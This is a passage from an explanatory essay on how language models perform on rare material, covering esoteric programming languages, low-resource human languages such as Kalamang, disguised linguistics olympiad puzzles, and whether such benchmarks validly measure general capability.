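Sharma and Chopra respond to this in an appendix. They point out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone doesn't reduce their accuracy to a few percent. They also say that models do nearly as well in Rust and other less common mainstream languages as in Python. In their view, greater difficulty lowers scores gradually rather than dropping them suddenly to zero. They cite a test of recognizing convex functions, in which scores fell gradually from about 1.0 for functions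 nested to a depth of 2 to about 0.2 at a depth of 100.

These comparisons don't really answer the objection. Proving a theorem and writing 24,500 characters of Brainfuck without a slip are difficult in different ways. Rust is rarer than Python, but its designers meant it to be usable. The convex functions may even support the objection, because they show that models lose accuracy when a problem has many layers to track, as a long Brainfuck program does.

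The paper's main text also attributes the benchmark's difficulty to scarce training text and, to a greater extent, deliberately strange syntax.

As evidence that the problems are feasible, the paper reports that one of its authors solved most of them using only the documentation and an interpreter. The agents worked under roughly the same conditions in June. In the original benchmark, two of the five prompting methods gave models no interpreter output, and the other three gave it for at most five rounds of corrections. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how an average programmer would do.

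The six agents' scores can serve as a rough check on whether lack of exposure is the main obstacle. If it were, the agents should score higher on languages with more public code.

| Language | Repositories with its tag on GitHub | Average score of the six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 35% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 84% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 48% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 48% |

Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages, and the agents did worst in it. Four languages are too few to establish a trend, and all of them are so rare compared with Python that the differences among them may not matter. But how awkward each language is to use seems to explain the order of the results better than how rare it is. Whitespace has commands for addition and for reading and printing whole numbers, and it is a fairly ordinary language once a generator handles the invisible characters.

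The original scores were most likely low because the languages are awkward and models haven't had the practice that might have made up for it. Sharma and Chopra concede that separating these causes would take a controlled experiment. Researchers could invent a small language whose syntax is no more complicated than that of a familiar one, train models on different amounts of code in it, and compare the results. Sharma and colleagues also suggest creating a new language, so that models start with no exposure to it, since even the rarest public language may have appeared in their training data.

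Similarity to a known language also seems to matter. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study in which worked examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language based on Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. A model that can write Python could treat many Pyth commands as abbreviations, but it has no comparable aid for Befunge-98.

### Languages that people use

Many companies have their own languages, configuration formats and programming tools that rarely appear in public text. Private languages are difficult to study in public, so Sharma and colleagues used esoteric languages as a stand-in, including Brainfuck, in which few people need programs. They also cite two evaluations by the software company Convex in which models broke rules specific to its platform.

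Brainfuck is an imperfect stand-in for a company's own language. Companies usually create a language to make some task easier, and an agent can often learn from thousands of existing programs in it. But the documentation may be out of date, and there may be no quick way to check whether a program is right. Results from Brainfuck therefore can't show whether an agent would do better or worse with a company's language.

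danluu's *What's the best programming language for coding agents?* describes a test that is closer to ordinary work. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to write a decoder for zstd, a widely used compression format, in many different languages. The agent had the official specification but no internet access, and it didn't see the tests. Its solutions tended to be more correct and cheaper in languages that are more common on GitHub, though the correlation was weak to moderate. It did poorly in assembly language and some relatively obscure languages.

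This suggests that agents still do worse in rare languages when they have tools and the task is realistic. But they may also do better in popular languages because the error messages are clearer, and assembly language is harder for people as well. danluu suspects that the gap also exists because AI companies generate less practice material for obscure languages. If so, counting public code would understate the gap in exposure. The result also comes from a single task, and danluu warns that closely related tasks can give quite different results.

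An earlier comparison favored J, an unusually compact language, because J solutions averaged only about 70 tokens. The problems in that comparison were trivial, however, and danluu correctly predicted that J's advantage would disappear on a larger task.

### Results from newer models

Models from late 2026 do very well in at least one unusual language. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) tested 16 of them on TIS-100, a puzzle game in which the player programs a grid of twelve processors. Each processor can store two numbers and 15 lines of code, and neighboring processors have to wait for each other to exchange values, so even multiplying two numbers takes some planning.

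The models received the game and its manual and had 10 to 45 minutes for each of 55 puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 55, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, solved 45. These scores aren't comparable with the Brainfuck scores because the TIS-100 language is much more like ordinary assembly language and the puzzles have no matching Python versions.

Memorization could explain some of the success. Players have been improving their solutions on a public leaderboard for about a decade, and although Wincon withheld it during the test, parts of it may have been in the training text. But the models also found 133 solutions, across 18 of the puzzles, that no player's solution had matched or beaten on all three of the game's scores at once (speed, number of processors and number of instructions). Wincon counted a solution only if it passed 100,000 tests.

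A model can't have copied these programs whole from the leaderboard, though some may be slightly changed versions of known ones. Players then studied the models' programs and improved on most of them within days.

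## Human languages with little written text

People speak about 7,000 languages, but researchers have found web text in only about 1,500 of them. A model could still be useful in a language that its training text barely covers, because it might learn the language from materials in its prompt or apply facts it learned in English.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. It does have a 500-page grammar book by the linguist Eline Visser and a dictionary with more than 3,000 definitions. Over half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, so a model that could learn from such books would help with thousands of languages.

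In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues turned the Kalamang material into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). A model receives the grammar book, a word list and example sentences with translations, then translates new sentences between Kalamang and English. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* describes how Garrett Tanzer, who didn't know Kalamang, provided a human comparison. Tanzer read the grammar book for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the example sentences and the internet for reference. All the models did worse, and Claude 2 came closest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can take in a whole book at once, later came close to Tanzer's level.

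That result is less impressive than it sounds. MTOB has only 50 test sentences in each direction, and they are short and easy. Tanzer may also have learned from the test sentences along the way. In Google's evaluation, a person who wasn't fluent in Kalamang rated their own translations as well as the model's.

The usual automatic score, chrF, compares sequences of one to six characters in a translation with those in a reference translation:

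chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. A variant called chrF++ also counts matching words and word pairs. Scores for both chrF and chrF++ run from 0 to 100.

A wrong answer can score well on this measure. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Ulwa language, in which "kahma" means "iguana" and "kahmanama" means "your iguana" when "your" refers to several people. Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which uses the wrong possessive and puts it in the wrong place. The formula would give this answer a score of about 72.

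### Explanations and example sentences

A grammar book contains both explanations of the rules and translated examples, so a good MTOB score doesn't show that a model learned any grammar. Aycock and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two by hand and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of Google's model. They combined the two MTOB test sets into one set of 100 sentences. The table shows chrF++ scores.

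| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five similar example sentences for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Translations into English were as good with the examples alone as with the whole book. Translations into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but this advantage shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers put the examples into a cleaner format with a word-by-word gloss. Scores were higher still with a few well-chosen sentences, which contained less than a hundredth as much text as the book.

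The researchers attribute most of the differences to vocabulary. Scores rose roughly linearly with the share of the test's distinct words that appeared in the prompt. Vocabulary would explain why the explanations helped at all, since they presumably still mention many Kalamang words. The analysis covers only a small number of prompts, though, so it can't rule out a small benefit from the grammar itself.

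Gemini could already translate from English into Guarani to some extent, and the book made its translations worse. It scored 26.6 with no materials, 25.8 with the book's examples and 22.2 with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the Kalamang examples, which took an hour on one graphics processor. This model scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse on translation into English.

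Later studies have mostly agreed that grammar adds little. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reports that Pei and colleagues also found no improvement from grammatical information, and that asking the model to reason step by step made its translations worse. Hus and Anastasopoulos tried grammar books for 16 languages. When the model had both dictionary entries and the whole book, its translations into English from Kalamang, Chuvash and Dogri had chrF++ scores of 25 to 55, and *Speaking of Language* (2026) calls them "almost usable". The lowest of these scores is below Gemini's on Kalamang with the explanations alone, so "almost usable" seems generous for some of the translations.

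### Testing rules without examples

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, dispute the conclusion that models can't use grammatical descriptions. They invented pairs of languages and gave models the rules and vocabulary but no example sentences. Each rule has one half for each language. This small grammar covers a fragment of English and Japanese:

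| Rule | English half | Japanese half |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | subject, then verb phrase | subject, then verb phrase |
| Verb phrase | verb, then object | object, then verb |
| Words | I; open; the box | watashi wa; akemasu; hako wo |

To translate "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu", a model has to identify "open the box" as the verb phrase, reverse its two parts, and replace the words. Every sentence in the invented languages has a known correct translation, so the test could require an exact match. In this test, overlap scores such as chrF++ substantially overstated accuracy.

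GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules approached the several thousand that a human language would need, and also fell for sentences longer than 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference, but models had trouble when verbs in the target language changed with the subject.

The models also did worse in less common scripts. Accuracy was highest for the Latin alphabet, lower for Cyrillic, lower again for Hebrew, and very poor for Hebrew with vowel marks. The differences might reflect how much text the models had seen in each script. They can't reflect how often the models had seen the words, which were all invented.

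These results show that a model can apply rules without seeing examples if the rules are few and precise, but not that it can extract such rules from 500 pages written for linguists. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which may explain some of the disagreement. In both studies, though, vocabulary was a large part of the difficulty. In the invented languages, the most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the list, making up a word and leaving a word untranslated.

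### Training a model to use the materials

Developers can also train a model to make better use of the language materials it receives. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues did this with two small models in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), using 11 languages or language varieties that did not include Kalamang. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, translated sentences and passages from a grammar book where available. The model wrote out its reasoning and a translation, and the reward was the translation's chrF score.

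The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on five unrelated languages outside its training set rose from 18 to 27 after training. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the correct translations, its average fell to 9, although it did better on the languages in its training set. The model apparently learned those languages by imitation but lost some of its ability to learn a new one from the prompt.

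The researchers then trained and tested separate versions with parts of the prompt missing. These are the chrF scores for Kalamang, which aren't comparable with the chrF++ scores above:

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, example sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Without grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Without example sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Without dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
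| None of these | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Grammar passages again helped least, but each prompt included only two, which a program chose by how much text they shared with the sentence. A passage about the right rule may share few words with the sentence it applies to. *Reasoning over Grammar* mentions an earlier study in which finding the relevant rule was a bottleneck, so the search may be part of the problem.

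Without the materials, the trained model translated a sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam sees and hears the sound." With them, it produced "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold," which gets the tense wrong but keeps most of the meaning.

### Puzzles in disguised languages

Linguistics olympiads test the same ability on a smaller scale. Secondary school students get a few words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the rules, and translate new ones. The puzzle contains everything they need. However, a model may already know the language and answer without working out the rules.

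*Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) raised this concern about OpenAI's o1, which completely solved 19 puzzles from a British collection, mostly in well-known languages. Only four of the 19 were from the two hardest levels, so difficulty may explain some of this pattern.

Khouja and colleagues dealt with the problem by changing the spelling of the languages in 82 puzzles. They couldn't just swap letters at random, because many puzzles depend on how sounds are related. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u. A disguise has to keep these vowels in their pairs. Here is a made-up one that does:

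| Meaning | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless ("without a house") | evsiz | okmup |
| Unsalted ("without salt") | tuzsuz | ripmip |

The disguise swaps e with o and i with u, and replaces the consonants. A solver can still work out that the vowel in the ending depends on the vowel before it, but knowing Turkish no longer helps.

The researchers made up to six disguised versions of each puzzle and removed the names of the languages. The best scores fell from about 0.59 on the originals to 0.48 on the disguised versions, where 1 means every answer is exactly right. The drop was similar on five puzzles that had not yet appeared online. Memorized answers therefore can't fully explain the higher scores on the originals, and knowledge of the languages probably contributed.

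Strange spelling may also make a puzzle harder in itself. In a trial on six fairly easy puzzles, 172 people scored 5.7 percentage points lower on the disguised versions. On the same puzzles, models trained to reason lost 5.8 points, and all models lost 8.6 on average. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole drop from 0.59 to 0.48 as lost knowledge.

Models lost much more on some widely spoken languages, with average drops of 0.59 for Japanese and Finnish. On the harder puzzles, the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text, but the comparison of Tagalog with Icelandic showed that it is a poor one, so the true relationship between the drop and exposure could be stronger.

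*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published. The problems used Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo, which all have very little text online. Members of the official jury graded five systems' answers, including their explanations of the rules.

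Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth among the 255 human contestants. The lowest gold medal score was 70. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. A combination of four mid-sized open models scored only 20.3, even though the researchers used the solutions to pick the best of the four answers to each task.

Knowing about the languages doesn't seem to explain these results. In a separate test, removing the languages' names and background information lowered the scores of most of the seven models, but no model's change was statistically significant. The clearest drop for a single language was 5.8 points for Yélî Dnye, whose name is a clue because "Dnye" means "language" and one question asks about the phrase for "English language". Claude Opus 4.8 was also worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognizing real words from the five languages (52.5% against 75%, with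 25% expected by chance), but much better at solving the puzzles.

Models still had more trouble writing an unfamiliar language than reading it. Leading models averaged about 28% when translating English into Komnzo, though some of them did well when translating Komnzo into English. This resembles the cipher results, in which models struggled to write unlikely strings, although people also tend to find a new language harder to produce than to understand.

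### Facts that carry over from English

A model that can write in a language may still get few facts right in it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested an OLMo model on the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points during training to see when facts carry over from English. English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then hardly changed, while accuracy in most other languages remained far lower.

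In other languages, as in English, the model was more accurate on facts that appeared more often. But it also recalled some facts whose subject and answer, written in the language being tested, appeared together in relatively few documents. To find these facts, the researchers chose, for each language, the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. They then looked at the facts below that cut-off that the model got right.

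| Language | Cut-off, in documents | Facts recalled below it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 169 |
| Russian | 370 | 330 |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 373 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 209 |

The researchers attribute most of these successes to transfer from English, where the same facts are usually common. The successes were concentrated in questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on or which religion a person follows. Names of musical instruments and manufacturers also carried over, even into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Languages that do use it benefited on more kinds of questions, including people's citizenship, where the answers often look alike across languages. Bulgaria, for example, is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

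A language's alphabet seemed to matter more than how closely it is related to English. Performance on Greek, which belongs to the same family as English, stopped improving early in training, while performance on Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving.

Some of these successes may not come from transfer. There are only a few continents, so a model can often guess the right one. The cut-offs for Arabic and Turkish are so high that a fact just below them could occur in 3,000 documents, enough for a model to learn it directly. For languages that share an alphabet, the counts are also uncertain, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French.

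Better evidence comes from the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each question. When the model answered a question about a rare fact correctly, its representation of the question was closer to that of the English version than when it answered incorrectly. But the representations of questions it got wrong also moved closer to the English ones during training, and the model still didn't learn to answer them. Similarity to the English representation seems to help, but it isn't enough for the model to answer correctly.

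### The remaining gap and what translated tests miss

In April 2026, Petty and colleagues wrote that translation quality still differs greatly between languages with much training text and those with little, despite major efforts to collect more. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 65.2 without any materials when translating from Nepali into English, but 41.3 when translating the same sentences from Guarani.

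Progress on puzzles has been easier to see. GPT-3.5 got about 20% of answers exactly right on an early collection, and in 2024 the best model reached 38.7% on the harder problems in a larger one. Claude Opus 4.8 got 68% on the 2026 olympiad problems. The tests differ, but that alone can't explain so large an improvement. The gap in ordinary use may not have closed by as much, because a puzzle supplies every word and pattern the solver needs, while a model answering someone in Guarani has to know the language already.

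Most tests that compare languages use the same questions or sentences in each, which keeps the content constant but favors subjects that people discuss in many languages. The OLMo study does this with 1,197 facts. Such a test can't show whether a model knows about a local official or regional festival that people write about only in their own language. A model might also know more about a place in English than in the language spoken there. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* cites an earlier study in which English was often the best language for asking about a country's everyday knowledge, even for China.

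Translation can also introduce errors. If a translator misreads a question or chooses an unusual form of a name, a correct answer may be marked wrong. Spelling is a particular problem because many of these languages are mainly spoken and, according to NLP News, have no standard way of writing. Two fluent speakers might spell the same sentence differently, and chrF would give a lower score to the spelling that isn't in the reference. Fluent speakers could catch such cases, but Aycock and colleagues found it infeasible to recruit any for Kalamang.

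## What a score on rare material shows about capability

Researchers who test models on Brainfuck or Komnzo usually want to measure something more general than knowledge of those languages. Sharma and Chopra present their esoteric-language benchmark as a test of "genuine reasoning", and Sánchez and colleagues call olympiad puzzles a strong proxy for reasoning skills that generalize. The argument behind such tests has three steps:

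1. A high score on a mainstream benchmark may come from the large amount of training text on its subject.
2. Rare material takes that advantage away.
3. The score that remains therefore shows the model's underlying capability.

Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its review covered 445 benchmarks, and only 53.4% of them came with any evidence of construct validity, according to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

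*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes several philosophical accounts of validity. The most useful one here concerns the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to an interpretation. Under this account, the same score can support one interpretation and not another. GPT-5.4's score of 11.2% in Befunge-98 is good evidence of how many programs it gets right in a few attempts without a workspace, but poor evidence of whether it can learn the language.

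### Checking the argument

There is good evidence that coverage can raise mainstream scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the Olmo training corpus and found reworded versions of 76% of the questions in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two sets of programming problems. Training a model further on such duplicates raised its accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 or 11 points at realistic rates of duplication. The gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks. A model can evidently get better at a benchmark without getting much better at the skill it is meant to test, although the size of the effect varied between benchmarks.

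Testing a model on rare material only partly removes the advantage of prior exposure. Few subjects are completely absent from a model's training data, and the model can use what it learned about related ones. Questions about rare material may also have an unfamiliar format or require vocabulary the model lacks, so a low score could be due to either of these problems as well as to lack of exposure.

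"Capability" can mean doing well at something practised or coping with something new. A model that writes good Python because it has seen a great deal of Python is capable in the first sense, like a pianist who plays a sonata well after years of practice. The second sense is closer to reading new music at sight. Rare material tests this second ability, so a low score on it doesn't count against the first. Khouja and colleagues write that knowledge of a language inflates scores on their puzzles, and they are right if the scores are meant to measure reasoning. But someone who needs a Turkish translation needs a model that knows Turkish.

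### Other explanations and how to rule them out

A low score on rare material has at least five explanations other than a lack of general ability.

| Explanation of a low score | Control |
|---|---|
| The model lacks facts that it can't work out | Put the facts in the prompt |
| The task is harder in itself | Give both versions to people with the same materials |
| The format is unfamiliar | Ask very easy questions in the same format |
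| The evaluator didn't draw out the model's best performance | Vary the prompts and settings, and allow more attempts, reasoning and tools |
| The answer key is wrong | Have experts solve the questions independently |

Weak elicitation, the fourth of these explanations, is easy to overlook. Tools reversed the esoteric-language results, and a much smaller change made a large difference in an open competition that Sánchez and colleagues ran on the 2026 olympiad problems. Their own entry, which used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 9.4 out of 100, while the winning team scored 19.8 with the same model.

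Leading teams turned off a default setting that discourages repeated characters, which are common in these languages. Requiring answers in a structured data format lowered teams' scores by an average of 4.7 points. The winning score probably includes some luck, since teams made 731 submissions and could see their results on part of the test. Even so, the organizers' lower score was clearly not the best the model could do.

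Controls for format can be simple. To test whether models failed in Whitespace because they couldn't output the right sequence of spaces and tabs, Sharma and Chopra gave them the beginning of a correct program and found that the characters came out intact. Khouja and colleagues checked whether their disguised spellings broke words into unhelpful tokens. Splitting the words into single letters didn't improve a model's score, but this check is weak because that model got less than 9% of even the original questions right.

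Expert review matters more for rare subjects than for common ones because fewer people will notice a mistake in the answer key. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and confirmed that they could still be solved with the same reasoning.

High scores need controls too.

| Explanation of a high score | Control |
|---|---|
| The training text contained the material after all | Use material written after training, or remove the information needed to answer |
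| The developer trained the model on this type of task | Keep the questions private and test on a new variant |
| The model used its knowledge of a close relative | Disguise the material, or choose a subject with no close relative |

Removing the information needed to solve a question is an easy way to detect hidden knowledge. Khouja and colleagues did this with their puzzles, so that nobody could solve them by reasoning. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, in some cases because it could translate from Welsh, compared with 2% of the disguised versions.

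Targeted training is harder to rule out. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no commercial reason to train models on esoteric languages. That was probably true before the benchmark existed, but a well-known benchmark gives developers a reason to want a high score. To guard against targeted training, Sharma and Chopra planned to write at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting in November 2026.

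A high score, even a fair one, may show less than it seems to about how a model reached its answers. The olympiad jury found that models sometimes explained the same feature of a language in contradictory ways. In one problem, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a wrong account of how color words and nouns were related, then switched to the right one when a later question asked about it directly. Human contestants more often built one analysis that covered all the data. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers prompted the models separately for each question.

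### Designs that isolate exposure

Matched pairs are more informative when each problem has several rare versions, because the results also show how consistent a model is. GPT-5 averaged 48% on the disguised puzzles, but 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted its worst result among the versions of each question. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a solver with an 80% chance of solving each of six independent versions would get all six right only 26% of the time.

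A graded design uses several levels of exposure instead of two. The best version controls how often an example appears in training, as Huang and colleagues did when they inserted artificial tasks into the training text of OLMo models. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models, but they can vary how far a task departs from its usual form.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used letter puzzles to test language models. If "abcd" becomes "abce", then "ijkl" should become "ijkm". They made the puzzles less familiar by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or by replacing letters with symbols. For example, if "e" and "m" swap places in the alphabet, "abcd" becomes "abcm" and "ijkl" becomes "ijke".

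On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while three GPT models got much worse as the alphabets became stranger. The models could generally give the next letter in a new alphabet, a check Lewis and Mitchell adapted from Wu and colleagues, so they could follow the basic instruction. On the hardest puzzles, people and models did poorly with every alphabet. A test that is too hard even with familiar material can't show how much unfamiliarity lowers scores.

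In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to critics who had used altered alphabets in the same way. They found that GPT-4 reached roughly human level once it could run code to count positions in the alphabet. People also found the puzzles harder when they skipped letters. The models may therefore have had trouble with counting rather than with seeing the analogy.

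The strongest protection against hidden exposure is to use facts or languages invented after the model's training ended. A model can't recall an invented fact, so the evaluator has to supply it, and the test then measures learning from the prompt. Invented languages can still resemble real ones, and they stop giving this protection once they are published and enter new training text. Unpublished problems about an existing language, such as those from the 2026 olympiad, protect only against memorized answers. Web archives contain documents labeled as Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, though less than a megabyte of each. Claude Opus 4.8 did well on the Yup'ik problem and worst on the Yélî Dnye one, so this text doesn't seem to have determined its scores.

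### Comparing models with people

A human comparison group can help separate difficulty from exposure. Suppose an evaluator poses 100 programming problems in a familiar language and in a newly invented one. The model and a group of programmers get the same manual, tools and time. These numbers are invented:

| | Familiar language | New language | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
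| People | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

If the new language is simply harder, people should do worse in it as well. Subtracting their fall from the model's gives the part that difficulty doesn't explain:

excess fall = (100 − 20) − (95 − 75) = 60 points

This would be strong evidence that the model has a problem people don't have, but it would not show that the problem is a lack of exposure. The figure of 60 also depends on several assumptions.

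One assumption is that difficulty lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points for people and models. We could instead assume that it divides their odds of success by the same factor. People's odds fall from 19:1 to 3:1, a factor of about 6.3. If the model's true accuracy in the familiar language is 99%, the same factor would lower it to about 94%. Under this assumption, the unexplained fall is 74 percentage points.

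The subtraction also assumes that people's scores drop only because of difficulty. But programmers have practised the familiar language too, so some of their 20-point drop may come from lack of practice in the new one. If so, 60 points understates the effect of unfamiliarity on the model.

Some tasks may also be hard for models and easy for people, or the other way around, so a human group's results measure difficulty for models only roughly. Sánchez and colleagues compared how often human contestants and five AI systems met each of the jury's grading criteria and found a rank correlation of 0.57. Many of the same criteria were therefore hard for both, but models did relatively better on Komnzo and people on Iquito.

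Finally, the programmers and the model have to work under the same conditions. If the programmers could run their code and the model couldn't, the comparison would partly measure the value of running code. If the model reached 90% once it could run its code, its score would fall by 10 points, half as much as the programmers' score, and the apparent deficit would be gone. Chance also matters, though less in this example. With 100 problems, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

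Lewis and Mitchell ran such a comparison using three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver has to work out the missing cell. In some versions, they moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right, and in others they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Version | GPT-4 | People | Excess fall for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0% | 71.5% | |
| Blank in a random place | 47.7% | 77.1% | 38.9 points |
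| Symbols instead of digits | 79.2% | 70.4% | 0.7 points |

Moving the blank in the grid made a very large difference to GPT-4's score, while unfamiliar symbols made almost none. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions, so it wasn't just misreading the grid. Moving the blank may have mattered because a grid with its last cell missing resembles the pretraining task of continuing an unfinished text. The prompt also told GPT-4 to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, which left no room for reasoning. The result comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and may not hold for a current model that reasons before answering.

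The same calculation gives much smaller numbers for the disguised language puzzles. On the six puzzles that people also tried, the excess fall was 2.9 points for all models and 0.1 for those trained to reason. Neither is clearly different from zero. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the fall measured in 172 people would have a standard error of about 4.6 points.

A human group is useful even without the subtraction. *Response* (2023), a commentary on the original letter puzzles, used people's results only to confirm that the altered problems were sound. If most people can use the manual to solve a problem, the instructions make sense and an answer exists. This check needs far fewer assumptions than a precise estimate of the excess fall.

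### Rare material and new results

The new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 do not settle whether models can go beyond their training text. A model cannot copy a new theorem, but a result can be new in a subject that the training text covers very well, and most of these theorems are in such subjects. No document contains the particular proofs, but a huge number contain the definitions, known theorems and methods of proof.

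In an early example described by Sharma and Chopra, researchers gave 700 conjectures to an agent based on Google's Gemini. The conjectures were listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent solved five by itself and found published solutions to another eight. Even the people maintaining the database didn't know those eight solutions existed, so a solution to a problem listed as open still needs to be checked for novelty.

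New proofs are strong evidence that a model can combine well-covered ideas in ways nobody has written down. This ability should help in rarely discussed fields where the necessary ideas are familiar or fit in the prompt. For example, a mathematician can define an object that no one has studied, and in principle its properties follow from the definition. The olympiad puzzles are similarly self-contained.

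Reasoning ability helps much less when a model lacks the facts it needs. However good a model is at mathematics, it cannot deduce the Kalamang word for "dog" or the village where a minor poet was born. Many rarely discussed fields, such as the history of a small region or the maintenance of an unusual machine, depend on many such facts. Mathematical work is also easier to check, often by a program, whereas a wrong claim about a little-studied disease might go unnoticed for years. A model's success with new theorems is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do in these fields, but if it fails in them, a general inability to reason is unlikely to be the cause.

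### Do scores on rare material predict anything else?

If a rare-material test measures general ability, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests. Most benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu used twelve benchmarks and found that the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share.

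Several forecasting methods build on this pattern. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduce many benchmark scores to a few underlying dimensions and use these to predict performance on other tasks. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives each model a single number. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on some of the same benchmarks, then gives more credit for success on harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that models have strengths and weaknesses that one number can't capture, but finds that the number predicts most scores well.

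Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2, so when both are included, scores on different tests will correlate even if the tests measure different skills. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could be zero. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an earlier analysis of open models, Kearns (2026) removed the effect of model size instead. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

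A common factor also doesn't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce much the same correlations on ordinary benchmarks.

The post suggests testing whether models have one deep ability or several separate ones by using an uncontaminated benchmark on something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. Tests on rare material are natural candidates. Their scores should rise along with the rest if there is one deep ability, even if no developer trains for them, and should lag behind if the abilities are separate.

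The limited evidence suggests some shared ability. The six coding agents' ranking on esoteric languages closely matched their ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and matched their ranking on LiveCodeBench less closely (a correlation of 0.60). This is weak evidence because it covers only six agents and only coding tests. The large general factor is weak evidence too, because Zhu's twelve benchmarks mostly cover academic knowledge, coding, reading long documents and office work, which developers have strong reasons to train their models on.

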